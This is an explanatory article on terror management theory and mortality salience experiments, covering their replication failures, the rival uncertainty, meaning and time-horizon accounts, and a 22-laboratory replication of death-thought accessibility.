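# Reminders of death and attitudes to risk, politics and technology: what survives the replication crisis, and what it says about age and AI

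## What terror management theory claims and how it is tested

According to terror management theory, a theory in social psychology, people hold cultural beliefs and seek self-esteem partly to manage their fear of death. The American psychologists Sheldon Solomon, Jeff Greenberg and Tom Pyszczynski developed it in the 1980s. Researchers have since run hundreds of experiments on it, covering prejudice, patriotism, voting, smoking, dating and the design of robots. In most of them, researchers remind some people of their own death and others of something else, then test whether the two groups' judgments differ. Psychologists call the state that follows a reminder of death mortality salience.

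For about thirty years, the published results mostly agreed with the theory. Since 2019, large replications of the experiments have mostly found no effect, and psychologists now disagree about how much of the older work to believe.

### From Ernest Becker to a testable theory

The idea comes from the cultural anthropologist Ernest Becker, whose 1973 book *The Denial of Death* won a Pulitzer Prize the next year, shortly after he died at 49. Becker argued that humans want to stay alive, as other animals do, but only humans know that they will die. Nobody could function while fully facing that fact, he thought, so people live in a symbolic world in which some part of them outlives the body. For a believer that part is the soul. Greenberg gave the journalist Marc Parry a secular version, saying that his body will die but his writing, his influence on other people and his two children will remain.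 According to Parry's *Death Denial* (2015), interest in Becker soon faded, and academics regarded his work as untestable speculation.

Solomon, Greenberg and Pyszczynski had studied self-esteem and prejudice as graduate students at the University of Kansas, and they thought Becker had explained both. They recall first coming across his books in 1980 (Solomon, Greenberg and Pyszczynski (1998), *Tales from the Crypt*). When Solomon presented the theory at a Utah ski lodge in 1984, at least half the audience walked out before he had finished. The journal *American Psychologist* rejected their paper, and an editor told them that nobody would take the ideas seriously without evidence. They published the theory in 1986, in a book chapter on why people need self-esteem, and then looked for evidence.

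The theory's founders propose that two buffers protect people from anxiety about death. One is the cultural worldview, a shared set of beliefs that makes the world seem orderly, meaningful and lasting. It offers immortality to those who live by it, either literally, as in a religious afterlife, or symbolically, through children, great works, a fortune or membership of a nation that will outlast them. The other buffer is self-esteem, the belief that one is meeting the worldview's standards and so qualifies for its protection. Solomon and colleagues trace the link between self-esteem and protection to childhood. Parents give affection for good behaviour and withhold it for bad, so children come to associate being good with being safe. Later, the culture's standards of what is good replace the parents' standards.

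People cannot easily check a worldview against the facts, so they depend on others to share it. Someone with a different religion or politics is then a threat merely by existing, which is why a theory about death also covers prejudice and politics.

The theory's first prediction is that if self-esteem buffers anxiety, raising it should make people calmer under threat. The founders tested this by giving students false personality reports, some flattering and some neutral, and then showing them a seven-minute film that was either harmless or included an autopsy and an electrocution. Students who saw the gory film were more anxious than those who saw the harmless one, but only if their reports had been neutral. In a second experiment, students waited for an electric shock that never came while the researchers measured the sweat on their skin. Those who had just been told that they did brilliantly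 on an intelligence test sweated less.

The second prediction has generated far more research. If a worldview protects people from the fear of death, a reminder of death should make them need it more. They should give higher ratings to people and ideas that support their culture, and lower ratings to those that threaten it. Researchers call this worldview defence.

### The standard experiment

A student signs up for what she believes is a study of personality. She first fills in some ordinary questionnaires that hide the study's purpose. The next page looks like another personality test and has two open questions. One asks her to describe "the emotions that the thought of your own death arouses in you". The other asks her to write down, as specifically as she can, what she thinks will happen to her as she dies and once she is dead. She writes a few lines under each. *Mortality salience effects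 fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* (Sætrevik and Sjåstad, 2022) reports that 79.8% of the experiments in one large review used this task.

Students randomly assigned to the control group answer the same two questions about a different topic. In many of the founders' studies, that topic was watching television. Other researchers prefer dental pain, which is unpleasant but not fatal. If the death group differs from a dental-pain group, unpleasantness alone is a poor explanation for the difference.

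Next both students do something dull for a few minutes, such as filling in a mood checklist or reading a bland passage from a novel. Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, used a short news article about a renovated hotel, followed by four questions. This delay has a specific purpose in the theory.

Finally the researchers measure the outcome. The classic version comes from *Evidence for Terror Management Theory II* (Greenberg, Solomon and colleagues, 1990), which reports three experiments. American students read two essays, one broadly favourable to the United States and one hostile, and rated how likable and knowledgeable each author was. Everyone preferred the favourable author, but the students who had written about death preferred him by a wider margin. That extra margin is the worldview defence. The theory's founders later measured votes for invented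 candidates and, in one experiment, the grams of hot sauce that participants allotted to a person whose politics differed from their own. Studies have also measured donations to charity.

Some experiments measure only an earlier step, death-thought accessibility, which is how readily death-related words come to mind. Participants complete word fragments such as COFF_ _, which can become "coffee" or "coffin", and SK_ _L, which can become "skill" or "skull". Rife and colleagues used 25 fragments, six of which had a possible death-related answer, so scores could range from zero to six.

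### The first test

The theory's founders and their students first tested it on judges. In *Evidence For Terror Management Theory*, Rosenblatt, Greenberg and colleagues (1989) gave questionnaires to municipal court judges in Tucson, Arizona, and got 22 back. Half of the judges had the two death questions in their packet. All of them then filled in a mood checklist and read a realistic but invented case in which police had arrested a woman for prostitution. They had to set her bond, the sum she would have to pay to stay out of jail before trial. The researchers chose judges because their training should make them decide on the facts, and prostitution because it is a moral offence.

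Judges in the control group set an average bond of $50. Judges who had written about death set $455.

Five experiments with students followed, and each produced a gap in the same direction. The last column below gives the effect size d, the difference between two group averages in standard deviations, which measure how widely individuals differ. These values are approximate, calculated from the published test statistics on the assumption that the groups were about equal in size.

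| Experiment | Participants | Average bond after death reminder | Average bond in control group | Approximate d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 judges | $455 | $50 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 78 students, 51 of them in the main analysis | $283 | $132 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 32 students | $438 | $134 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 83 students | $538 | $102 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 36 students | $474 | $220 (wrote about eating), $290 (wrote nothing) | 1.0 |
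| 6 | 34 students | $400 | $100 | 1.3 |

The later experiments tested other explanations, such as that thinking about death puts people in a bad mood and makes them harsh. In the second experiment, only students who already disapproved of prostitution set a higher bond after the reminder of death ($414 against $78), and the reminder did not change how students rated the experimenter. In the third, students also recommended a reward for a woman who had helped the police catch a mugger. Those who had written about death gave her $3,476 and the others $1,112, which a bad mood would hardly explain. The fourth experiment put some students in front of a mirror to make them self-conscious, but this did not have the same effect as a reminder of death. In the fifth, the death questions did not increase arousal, measured by pulse and skin resistance. The sixth replaced the two questions with a fear-of-death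 scale and got the same result.

So people punished more harshly without feeling or showing any more anxiety, which is odd for a theory about terror. Rosenblatt and colleagues suggested that the defence works so quickly that the anxiety never reaches awareness. This may be right, but it means that a participant who feels no fear cannot count as evidence against the theory.

There is also some reason to doubt the numbers. A d of 2.4 is larger than the height difference between men and women, which is a little under two standard deviations, yet here it comes from writing two short answers. The judges' result is less reliable than the averages suggest. The published statistics imply that bonds in the death group had a standard deviation of about $600, which is more than the group's average. Since nobody can set a bond below zero, a few judges probably set very high bonds while others stayed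 near the usual figure. With eleven people in a group, two or three very high bonds can be enough to produce a striking result.

### Why the theory needs a delay

The delay entered the theory after Randolph Ochsmann, a psychologist at the University of Mainz in Germany, tried and failed to reproduce the early results. He had asked people to spend twenty minutes thinking about themselves dying, whereas the American task was two questions placed among other forms. According to Parry, Ochsmann did get the effect once he switched to the gentler reminder. Around the same time, Pyszczynski found a lump on his neck that might have been lymphoma. It was a cyst, but while he feared the worst, he thought about finding a good specialist and felt no urge to defend American culture.

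The founders concluded that people respond differently to death depending on whether they are consciously thinking about it. Pyszczynski, Greenberg and Solomon (1999), *A dual-process model of defense against conscious and unconscious death-related thoughts*, gives the full account. While people are thinking about death, they use what the paper calls proximal defences, pushing the thought away or telling themselves that death is a long way off. Wright (2024), in *Memento Mori*, gives planning to exercise more as an example. Worldview defence is a distal defence, which has no logical connection with death and begins only when the thought has left awareness but is still easy to bring to mind.

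On this account, the student suppresses thoughts of death after writing about it, so her death-thought accessibility (how easily death-related words come to mind) is low straight afterwards. A few minutes of distraction relax the suppression. Her death-thought accessibility then rises, though she is not thinking about death, and this is when she marks down the hostile essay. Marking it down defends her worldview, and her death-thought accessibility falls again.

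The theory's founders reported several results that fit this account. In experiments published in 1994, participants defended their worldview if they spent the interval after the death reminder searching a grid of letters for television words, but not if they searched for words such as "coffin". In later work, some participants had to hold an eleven-digit number in memory, which should leave too little attention for suppression. These participants immediately showed both high accessibility of death-related thoughts and worldview defence.

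The theory therefore predicts little or no worldview defence immediately after the reminder. This prediction is specific enough to fail, which counts in the theory's favour, but the delay also lets defenders explain any null result by saying that the timing was wrong. The early evidence does not fit the prediction well. Rosenblatt and colleagues did not control the timing in their first three experiments. In the fourth, some students set the bond before completing unrelated ratings and others set it afterwards, and the order made no difference. Perhaps the other forms in the packet created enough delay in both cases. Sætrevik and Sjåstad add that researchers have used delay tasks inconsistently ever since.

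### Judging whether a result is real

Psychologists usually call a result significant when chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 5% of the time. Whether a study reaches that mark depends on the size of the effect and the number of people. The older mortality salience literature has an average d of 0.82, which would put the typical person in the death group above about 79% of the control group. Two other common measures are g, which is d with a small correction for small samples, and r, a correlation that runs from −1 to 1.

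Statistical power is the probability that a study finds a significant result if an effect of a given size exists. If the true effect of a death reminder were half a standard deviation, a study with eleven people in each group would detect it about one time in five. Rife and colleagues planned for a much smaller effect, 0.19 standard deviations, and calculated that they would need at least 13 laboratories with 100 usable participants each to have a 95% chance of detecting it.

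Low power can also exaggerate the size of significant effects. With eleven people in each group, a difference has to reach roughly 0.9 standard deviations to count as significant, so any significant result will look large, whatever the true effect. The judges' experiment found a difference of about 0.92 standard deviations.

This matters because of publication bias, the tendency to publish significant results and leave null results unpublished. A histogram on the blog Replication Index shows hardly any effect sizes below zero in mortality salience studies. If the true effect were half a standard deviation, about one in eight studies as small as the judges' experiment should fall below zero by chance. Researchers presumably ran such studies but did not publish them, or kept analysing the data until they got a more favourable result.

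Flexible analysis means making choices about the data after seeing them, such as whom to leave out or which outcome to report. Sætrevik and Sjåstad describe a 2018 experiment in which a task with death-related words lowered self-esteem, but the effect appeared only after the researchers excluded some participants under a rule they had not registered in advance. Such an exclusion may be sensible, but a researcher with several sensible options can usually find one that gives the hoped-for result.

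The remedy is preregistration, in which researchers publicly commit to their hypotheses, sample and analysis before they see the data. Readers can then check whether the published analysis matches the registered plan. For their first experiment, Sætrevik and Sjåstad registered six hypotheses and a sample of 100 before they inspected any data.

In a multi-laboratory replication, many teams repeat one experiment and pool the results, which gives high statistical power and reduces the influence of any single team's habits. In *Many Labs 4* (Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff, 2019), 21 American laboratories repeated a 1994 terror management experiment with more than 2,200 people.

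Psychologists took up these tools during the replication crisis. From about 2011 they repeated well-known experiments with larger samples, and many did not get the original results. In 2015 a large collaboration reported repeating 100 published studies and getting a statistically significant result in little more than a third. A failed repetition does not prove the original wrong. Klein and colleagues point out that the original may have been a fluke, but that the effect may also depend on a time, a population or a detail of procedure that nobody has identified.

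Priming studies, which test the effects of subtle cues, did especially badly when repeated. In a famous one from 1996, students who had unscrambled sentences containing words about old age then walked more slowly down a corridor. A Belgian team repeated it in 2012 with more people and infrared timers and found no slowing. In studies like these, researchers looked for a brief cue's faint influence on later, apparently unrelated behaviour, often in a few dozen students. The participants were not supposed to notice the influence, so the researchers could not simply ask them whether the cue had worked.

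People notice a mortality salience reminder, since it asks them to write about their own death, but its effect is supposed to appear minutes later, outside awareness, on a topic unrelated to death. Sætrevik and Sjåstad note that few of the older studies checked whether the reminder had affected participants' thoughts, and few made their data public.

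## Four accounts of how death affects attitudes

Suppose that the student who wrote about her own death marks down the essay hostile to the United States. Terror management theorists would say that she is defending beliefs that protect her from the fear of dying. Other psychologists accept the result but think that writing about other subjects, such as feeling unsure of herself, would have worked as well. Sceptics doubt that the next few hundred students would do the same thing. A separate group of researchers, whose work grew out of the study of ageing, asks how people's choices change when they have fewer years left. The writing task is of little use to them, because a twenty-year-old student still expects to live for decades.

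These groups are sometimes arguing about different things. A psychologist could think every death-reminder experiment was a fluke and still believe that having ten years to live changes what people want.

### Death as a threat unlike any other

The case for terror management theory starts with arguments that don't depend on experiments. People can escape or recover from most threats, as when a student retakes a failed exam, but nobody recovers from death, and it takes away everything else a person cares about. In *What's Death Got to Do With It?*, a review of the theory's rivals, Hart (2019) adds an argument based on what different cultures believe. People in very different societies believe in an afterlife, and they tend to believe that the world is just. If they only wanted a consistent picture of the world, they could just as well see it as unjust. If they only wanted to feel good about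 themselves, the Christian doctrine that everyone is a sinner would be an odd choice. Beliefs that promise order and permanence make more sense if people need protection from death.

In the laboratory, the theory predicts more than worldview defence and the calming effect of self-esteem. According to *Terror Management Theory and the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Pyszczynski, Lockett and colleagues, 2021), threatening people's worldview or self-esteem should also bring death to mind. This prediction would be the hardest for a rival theory to explain. A psychologist who attributes these effects to uncertainty can explain why a death reminder makes an American more patriotic, but has no particular reason to expect that criticism of America would make that person complete COFF_ _ as "coffin".

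Since the early 2000s, many terror management theorists have counted close relationships as a third buffer, beside worldview and self-esteem. The psychologist Mario Mikulincer and his colleagues argued that people live on in the minds of those who love them. Hart reports that in their experiments, thinking about death made people feel more committed to their partners, while thinking about physical pain did not. People wanted the commitment even when they imagined the partner criticising them, so they were probably not just seeking self-esteem.

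Defenders think the theory itself predicts the conditions attached to it. If the delay is needed only because the student first pushes thoughts of death away, worldview defence should begin at once when researchers flash a death-related word too briefly for her to notice. Pyszczynski and colleagues report that it does.

The form of the defence should then depend on a person's culture and values. A reminder of death strengthens the values a person already holds, so it may make one person more generous and another more vindictive. It should also push liberals and conservatives further apart, although some studies suggest that it makes both more conservative.

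The terror management health model applies the same reasoning to risk. While people are consciously thinking about death, they either take better care of themselves or deny that they are in danger. Once the thought has faded, they do whatever supports their self-esteem, which may be good or bad for their health. The model predicts that a driver who prides himself on his nerve will speed up, and one who prides himself on never having had an accident will slow down. The average effect across the two drivers could be zero, and a defender of the model would say that reporting only the average hides both changes.

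### Small samples and a theory that fits everything

Sceptics point to the published record. Replication Index's *Is Terror Management Theory Immortal?* (2022) found that 95% of the published tests it analysed were significant, which would be plausible if nearly all the studies had high statistical power. The analysis estimates their real success rate from how far the significant results lie beyond the threshold, because high-powered studies produce many results far past it, while weak studies mostly produce results just past it. The estimate is 9%, and its margin of error includes the 5% that chance alone would produce, so all the significant results could be false positives.

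This means only that the older experiments cannot distinguish a small effect from none, which is why sceptics put more trust in large preregistered replications. Some sceptics are less cautious. Replication Index's *R.I.P Terror Management* (2025) suggests that a new review of more than 800 studies may finally discredit the theory.

Sceptics also object to the number of moderators, the conditions or personal traits that are supposed to switch an effect on, off or into reverse. A researcher who finds no overall effect can test for one among women, among people with low self-esteem, or among those who had the longer delay. Each test has a 5% chance of a false positive when there is no real effect, so with ten independent tests the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Hart, who is sympathetic to the theory, notes that researchers sometimes find an effect only in certain groups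 when they would expect it in everyone, and sometimes the reverse. He knows of no satisfactory explanation for this, though sceptics would attribute it to noise.

Terror management theorists can count the evidence in their favour whether or not reminders of death make people anxious. The theory's founders could explain why people in their early experiments felt no more anxious after writing about death. *Putting the Terror in Terror Management Theory*, a later review of work by supporters of the theory, reports that reminders do raise anxiety in some people.

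It is hard to think of a response to the COVID-19 pandemic that would have counted against the theory. Pyszczynski and colleagues argue that fear of death drives people's attitudes to the virus whether they think it is a major threat or a minor inconvenience. They interpret wearing a mask, comparing the virus to seasonal flu, binge-watching television and joining a protest against police violence all as defences against the thought of death.

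The delay rule can be criticised on the same grounds. *Implications of the Death-Thought-Suppression-and-Rebound Assumption*, a comment on the replication by Rife and colleagues, argues that the idea that people first suppress thoughts of death was an assumption made after the fact, and that later experiments contradict it.

This weakens after-the-fact explanations more than the theory itself. Researchers could ask drivers what they take pride in, register the prediction that the bold ones will speed up and the careful ones slow down, and only then collect the data, though few of the older studies worked that way. If such predictions kept coming true, the moderators would be a strength of the theory.

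Sceptics doubt that writing a few lines about death in a psychology laboratory changes people's attitudes. They predict that in large preregistered experiments the average difference between groups will be close to zero whatever the researchers measure, and that a moderator found in one study will usually fail to appear in the next. They can still accept that people fear death and that a terminal diagnosis changes them.

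### Uncertainty and lost meaning

Some psychologists who accept the results think that terror management theorists have misread them. Around 2000, Kees van den Bos in the Netherlands and Ian McGregor in Canada, each working with colleagues, found that people who thought about being uncertain defended their worldviews much as people did after thinking about death. Van den Bos's account, which became known as uncertainty management, concerns doubts about oneself, such as whether you married the right person, rather than gaps in factual knowledge, such as not knowing the capital of Mongolia. People find this kind of doubt unpleasant, and cultural norms relieve it by showing them how to live and whether they are living properly. On this account, the student marks down the hostile essay because the death questions left her unsure of herself.

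In McGregor's version, conflicting goals make a person anxious, and throwing herself into a conviction or a project relieves the anxiety. *Security and uncertainty in contemporary delayed return cultures*, a later statement of this approach, applies it to societies in which people work now for rewards that arrive much later. In these societies, someone whose progress stalls becomes anxious and preoccupied with herself until she can make progress again.

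The meaning maintenance model covers other threats as well as death. Heine, Proulx and Vohs (2006), in *The Meaning Maintenance Model*, introduce it with a 1949 experiment in which the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman showed people altered playing cards, such as a black queen of hearts. At first most people saw nothing wrong, because they perceived the black hearts as red. After repeated viewings most of them worked it out. About 10% could see that something was odd but could not say what, and these people often became distressed. One of them was no longer sure what a spade looked like. The cards did not threaten anyone's life or self-esteem. Heine and colleagues conclude that people need the world to fit together in the ways they expect, and they define meaning as these expected connections.

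When something breaks one of the connections, a person can restore order somewhere else, which Heine and colleagues call fluid compensation. A man whose friends have dropped him might become more patriotic, since he can still believe in his country. Death is an especially severe disruption because it will cut the connection between a person and everything she knows, but smaller disruptions should produce similar responses. Hart describes an experiment in which mismatched word pairs such as "turn-frog" seemed to make people favour harsher punishment for a prostitute, much as the judges in Tucson had done after writing about death.

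Proulx and Inzlicht's *The five As of meaning maintenance* expands the model into a general theory of how people respond when something violates their expectations. People may explain the anomaly away (assimilation), change their beliefs to fit it (accommodation), hold more firmly to an unrelated belief (affirmation), look for patterns elsewhere (abstraction) or create something new (assembly). Routledge and Vess (2012), in *More than meets the eye*, admire the model but find its broad claims overambitious, including that one motive drives all these responses and that people can substitute one response for another.

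Other psychologists emphasise the loss of personal control as a source of threat. Still others point out that a frightened person needs allies, and that agreeing loudly with one's own group is a good way to get them. All these accounts have similar practical implications, which Hart (2019) describes for politics in *The Influence of Psychological Security Maintenance on Political Decision Making*. People should become more committed to their political views after a threat to any important part of their lives, including a failing relationship, and an election defeat should itself be a threat.

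Terror management theorists reply that absurd word pairs such as "turn-frog" might weaken the sense that the world is orderly, a sense that, on their theory, keeps death out of mind. Hart says there is some limited evidence for this.

This reply conflicts with the founders' earlier argument that death was special partly because other unpleasant topics, such as exams and dental pain, did not set off the defences. Hart points out that, by their own theory, exams should set them off, because the prospect of failing threatens self-esteem, threats to self-esteem should raise death-thought accessibility, and raised accessibility should trigger the defences. If thinking about exams has no effect, at least one of those steps is wrong. If it does have an effect, then finding that other threats work too is not evidence against terror management theory.

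The meaning model has a different weakness. If any broken expectation is a threat, as the model holds, pleasant surprises should make people defensive. Hart reports that he did not become defensive when a curry unexpectedly failed to give him heartburn. He also has stronger evidence. People who are insecure in their relationships expect to be let down, yet they become less defensive when they imagine being loved and more defensive when they imagine the break-up they expect. Defensiveness therefore seems to depend on what people want as well as what they expect.

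Small children turn to a parent for comfort well before they understand death, so Hart's security system model proposes that adults' defences grew out of an older system for coping with distress. Awareness of death may explain why those defences are so elaborate and so concerned with permanence, without being the source of all of them.

Experiments have trouble separating these accounts. Death threatens relationships, self-esteem and meaning all at once, so nobody can design a reminder of death that leaves those alone. Death is also probably among the strongest threats a researcher can raise, so if people react more to it than to dental pain, that may be because it is a stronger threat. The sceptics' doubts about terror management experiments also apply to most of the experiments on uncertainty and meaning, which come from the same field and period. Steven Heine, who helped devise the meaning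 model, also co-wrote the 2025 review of more than 800 terror management studies.

### Being reminded of death and being close to it

None of the accounts so far depends on how long a person has left to live. A reminder of death lasts minutes, and researchers can randomly assign people to receive one, whereas closeness to death is a lasting feature of someone's situation. In rich countries, a 25-year-old can expect to live over fifty more years and a 75-year-old roughly twelve. The writing task makes a 25-year-old think about death without bringing it any nearer, while a 75-year-old may go a week without thinking about it. Death anxiety, a person's lasting level of fear of death, is distinct from both and could be high or low in either person.

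Serious illness both reminds people of death and brings them closer to it, but even there researchers have found it useful to separate the two. *Applying terror management theory to patients with life-threatening illness*, a systematic review, found only six original studies. In one, Australian researchers interviewed 17 cancer survivors and three partners and caregivers, and analysed published narratives. They used "mortality salient" for people who were aware of death as a fate that everyone eventually shares, and who tended to look to others for validation. They used "death salient" for a different kind of awareness.

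The laboratory experiments give no support for explaining disagreements between generations by treating an old person as a young person who is reminded of death all the time. *Mortality Salience Effects on the Life Expectancy Estimates of Older Adults* offers a terror management account of ageing. It suggests that older people find it harder to meet their culture's standards of value and find less agreement with their view of the world, which strains their buffers. This is an additional argument about old age, and it could be right or wrong whether or not the writing task works.

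### Having fewer years left

The psychologist Laura Carstensen proposed socioemotional selectivity theory in the early 1990s. She thought older people chose to have smaller social circles than younger people, whereas psychologists had tended to attribute the difference to decline and bereavement. *Taking time seriously* (Carstensen, Isaacowitz and Charles, 1999) divides social goals into acquiring knowledge and managing emotions. Someone who sees a long future ahead puts knowledge first, because what she learns and whom she meets now may be useful for decades, so she goes to the party full of strangers. Someone who sees little time left has less use for such contacts and spends the evening with an old friend. In this theory, her choice depends on her time horizon, the number of years she still expects to live, and doesn't require her to fear death or suppress thoughts of it.

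The theory is about how much time people think they have left, and age matters mainly because older people usually expect less. Researchers can therefore test it by changing that expectation while age stays the same. Reed and Carstensen (2012), in *The Theory Behind the Age-Related Positivity Effect*, report that when experimenters lead older people to imagine a longer future, their goals come to resemble those of the young. They also report that age differences in goals disappeared after the September 11 attacks and during the SARS epidemic in Hong Kong, when life seemed fragile to everybody. That last result fits the theory, but an epidemic shortens people's expected future and reminds them of death at the same time, so the two effects are hard to separate in practice.

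Because people's time horizons shorten gradually, their behaviour should change gradually too. *Future Time Perspective*, a commentary from Carstensen's side of the field, reports that social networks shrink fastest when people are in their thirties and forties, long before bereavement could explain it. People begin to report limits on their future at around 50, and around 60 they increasingly say that time is running out. Age is only a rough guide, because some 70-year-olds feel they have a lot of time left.

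The evidence on well-being does not always fit the theory. Carstensen proposed that older people tend to feel better than younger ones because they pay more attention to emotional goals, so a shorter time horizon should go with greater well-being. Chu and Carstensen (2022), in *Revisiting the Role of Perceived Time Horizons in Socioemotional Selectivity Theory*, acknowledge several studies that did not find this, and some in which a shorter horizon went with lower well-being. The theory's central idea is also loosely defined, a problem that sceptics see in terror management theory too. *Emotionally Meaningful Goals in Late Adulthood* (Fung and Fung, 2024) reviewed the studies published since 1992 and found that researchers had counted several different things as emotionally meaningful goals, from preferring the positive to the negative to wanting to be close to people.

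Economists can explain many of the same differences without assuming that people's goals change. Suppose that learning to use a new device takes 120 hours and then saves ten hours a year. If a person values each year's hours 3% less than the previous year's, the savings are worth about 266 hours to someone with 54 years left and about 100 hours to someone with twelve. Learning to use the device therefore makes sense for the younger person but not for the older one, even if they are equally curious and good with machines.

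Risks to life work differently, because someone with fewer years left has less to lose. Let V be the value of a person's remaining years, p the chance that a gamble kills her, and b the benefit if it does not. The gamble is worth taking if (1 − p)(V + b) > V, that is, if b > pV/(1 − p). If the risk of death is 1% and each remaining year counts as one unit, the person with 54 years left should want a benefit worth more than half a year of life, while the person with twelve should accept one worth about six weeks.

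This holds only if the benefit is the same size for both. If the gamble makes every remaining year 5% better, the younger person also has more to gain, V cancels out, and the two should make the same choice. If the benefit arrives in twenty years, the older person will probably not live to see it. Financial gambles are different because a young person who loses her savings has decades to earn them back. So there is no reason to expect a single answer to whether older people should take more risks.

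Many older people also care about what happens to their grandchildren, which gives them a reason to value benefits they will not live to see. And people do not seem to match the value they place on future benefits very closely to the years they have left. *Differential Effects of Fundamental and Longitudinal Life History Trade-Offs on Delay Discounting*, which takes an evolutionary approach, reports only a weak and non-significant link between people's orientation towards the future and how they valued delayed rewards.

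### What each account predicts

On trust in technology, Zarzeczna and Preston (2025), in *Meaning in Science as a Response to Existential Threat*, contrast two explanations of why a non-religious person who has been reminded of death may value science. Terror management theorists would say she values it as part of a worldview that will outlast her. Meaning theorists would say she values it because it makes sense of the world, with no thought of immortality. Zarzeczna and Preston also cite research in which people whose sense of control had been shaken believed more strongly in social progress. The time-horizon entries below combine Carstensen's theory with the economic reasoning.

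| Account | Risk taking | Politics | Trust in technology | A 75-year-old compared with a 25-year-old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terror management | After a reminder and a delay, more or less risk, depending on what supports self-esteem | Stronger attachment to one's own side, or a conservative shift | Rises if science or progress is part of one's worldview, falls if it threatens that worldview | Older person's buffers are under more strain |
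| Sceptics | Reminder has no reliable effect | Same | Same | Reminder has no reliable effect at either age; age gaps have other causes |
| Uncertainty or lost meaning | Any equally strong threat has the same effect as death | Firmer convictions after any serious threat | More faith in science or progress after a loss of order or control | Age matters only if it makes life feel less certain or coherent |
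| Time horizon | More willing to risk life for an immediate benefit, less willing to invest for a distant one | More support for policies that pay off soon, unless concern for descendants outweighs this | More interest in tools that help now or keep loved ones close, less in novelty | Lasting differences that shrink when both imagine the same number of years left |

To test terror management theory against its rivals, researchers would need to compare death with an equally upsetting threat and check whether that threat also brings death-related words to mind. If it produced worldview defence without bringing such words to mind, the rivals would have the better explanation. Current word-fragment tests are poorly suited to this because researchers usually count only death-related words, so they cannot tell whether a threat has made people think of death or of unpleasant things in general. If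 large preregistered studies found no worldview defence after any of these threats, the sceptics would be right about the rivals too.

Researchers could also have people write about death and then immediately ask how long they expect to live. Terror management theorists expect people to respond by thinking of death as further away, so the estimates should stay the same or rise. A reminder can affect attitudes through people's time horizon only if the estimates fall. The study of older adults' life-expectancy estimates mentioned above is such an experiment.

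Explaining age differences requires other evidence. If a gap in attitudes between 25-year-olds and 75-year-olds closes when both imagine having ten years left, the time horizon is a good explanation. If the gap stays, the cause may be health, money or when people grew up. Repeated surveys over several decades can help, because attitudes formed in youth should stay with a generation as it ages, while the effects of a shortening horizon should appear in each generation as it gets old.

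## Whether the writing task brings death to mind

A reminder of death has to bring death to mind before it can change anyone's attitudes. Rife and colleagues tested this step on its own in 22 laboratories across 11 countries, and found that writing about death made death-related words come to mind only slightly more easily. The effect was strongest straight after the writing, when terror management theorists expect it to be weakest.

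### Measuring death thoughts

Researchers can't simply ask people whether they are thinking about death, because the question would make them think about it. Instead they usually ask people to complete word fragments such as COFF_ _, and hide the purpose by including many that have no death-related answer.

The main alternative is the lexical-decision task. Strings of letters appear on a screen, and participants press one key for real words and another for non-words. If they respond unusually fast to words such as "killed", death is presumably close to mind. Researchers can include unpleasant words unrelated to death, such as "fail", to check that the effect is specific to death (Darrell, 2018, *Die at the Right Time*).

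The fragment task is a crude measure. At the English-language laboratories, students who had written about dental pain gave death-related answers to roughly two of the six fragments that could be completed that way, so any effect of the death reminder has to appear as an increase above that number.

Leung, Chew and Caltabiano (2024), in *Do Pandemics Trigger Death Thoughts?*, suspect that the task's poor sensitivity explains one of their null results. They asked 203 people to write about their own death, a severe flu, a mild flu or dental pain, and found no significant differences in death-related words, with or without a delay. A second experiment, with 163 people, used the lexical-decision task and again found no significant effect of writing about death. People who imagined catching a severe flu recognised death words about 50 milliseconds faster than those who wrote about dental pain,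 but they also recognised positive words faster by almost the same amount, so they may just have been quicker at the task. Both experiments had only about 25 people in each group, too few to detect a small effect reliably.

### The experiment in 22 laboratories

*Testing the Death Thought Suppression and Rebound Hypothesis*, by Rife and colleagues, repeated an experiment by Trafimow and Hughes (2012). Students took part online, without an experimenter present. They wrote about either their own death or dental pain, and then some read the news article about a hotel before doing a word task, while others went straight to the task. Some did the fragment task. Others did the word-generation task that Trafimow and Hughes had used, making five words from 19 jumbled letters that could spell "kill" and "tomb". The software randomly assigned each student's writing topic, word task and whether they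 read the article.

The researchers excluded about a quarter of the 4,641 students who took part, for reasons such as knowing about terror management theory, leaving questions blank or finishing in under five minutes. The table gives the pooled differences in the number of death-related words. The 95% intervals in brackets show the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well.

| Comparison | Fragment task | Generation task |
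|---|---|---|
| Death against dental pain | 0.17 more (0.06 to 0.29) | 0.06 more (0.01 to 0.10) |
| Death without a delay against death with a delay | 0.20 more (0.08 to 0.31) | 0.11 more (interval misprinted) |
| Death without a delay against the other three groups combined | not given | 0.08 more (0.01 to 0.14) |

On the fragment task, writing about death produced about one extra death-related word for every six people. Scores at most laboratories had a standard deviation near 1, so the effect size d is roughly 0.17. The typical student who wrote about death scored higher than about 57% of those who wrote about dental pain. On the generation task, there was one extra word for every 17 people.

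The effect also varied between laboratories by more than chance would explain. On the fragment task, the death group had the higher average at 16 of the 22 laboratories. At Michigan State University, which had the most participants, the two groups' averages were identical. If the laboratories' true effects follow a bell curve with the spread that Rife and colleagues estimated, the effect would be zero or negative at about one laboratory in five.

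The paper contains several apparent misprints. The number of participants is 3,447 in the abstract and 3,415 in the results section, but the laboratories' totals add up to 3,414. In one sentence the extra 0.08 words belong to the comparison groups, but in the laboratory averages and the paper's conclusions they belong to students who wrote about death and had no delay. The printed interval for the delay effect on the generation task is −0.02 to −0.03, which excludes the estimate of −0.11. An interval from −0.20 to −0.03 would fit.

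None of these slips changes the overall pattern. David Lishner and Christopher Groves, who had earlier caught an error in the replication's analysis code, found the same pattern when they analysed the data themselves. Their published comment, *Multilab Replications Provide Theoretical and Methodological Insight*, reports that students who wrote about death without a delay scored 0.25 standard deviations above the other groups on the fragment task and 0.14 above them on the generation task. The generation result just misses significance under a test that allows for unequal variation between groups, so the fragment result is firmer. Lishner and Groves also point out that, on the fragment task, only one of the 22 laboratories had a significant result for this comparison on its own. Most of the laboratories were too small to detect the effect without pooled data.

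### Why the delay result is a problem for the theory

If people suppress thoughts of death at first, as the theory holds, death-thought accessibility should start low and rise. Students at 16 of the 22 laboratories showed the opposite on the fragment task, producing more death-related words without the delay than with it. According to Leung and colleagues, Trafimow and Hughes had consistently found raised accessibility immediately after the reminder across five experiments. In the last one, they told some participants to avoid thinking about death, and accessibility went up.

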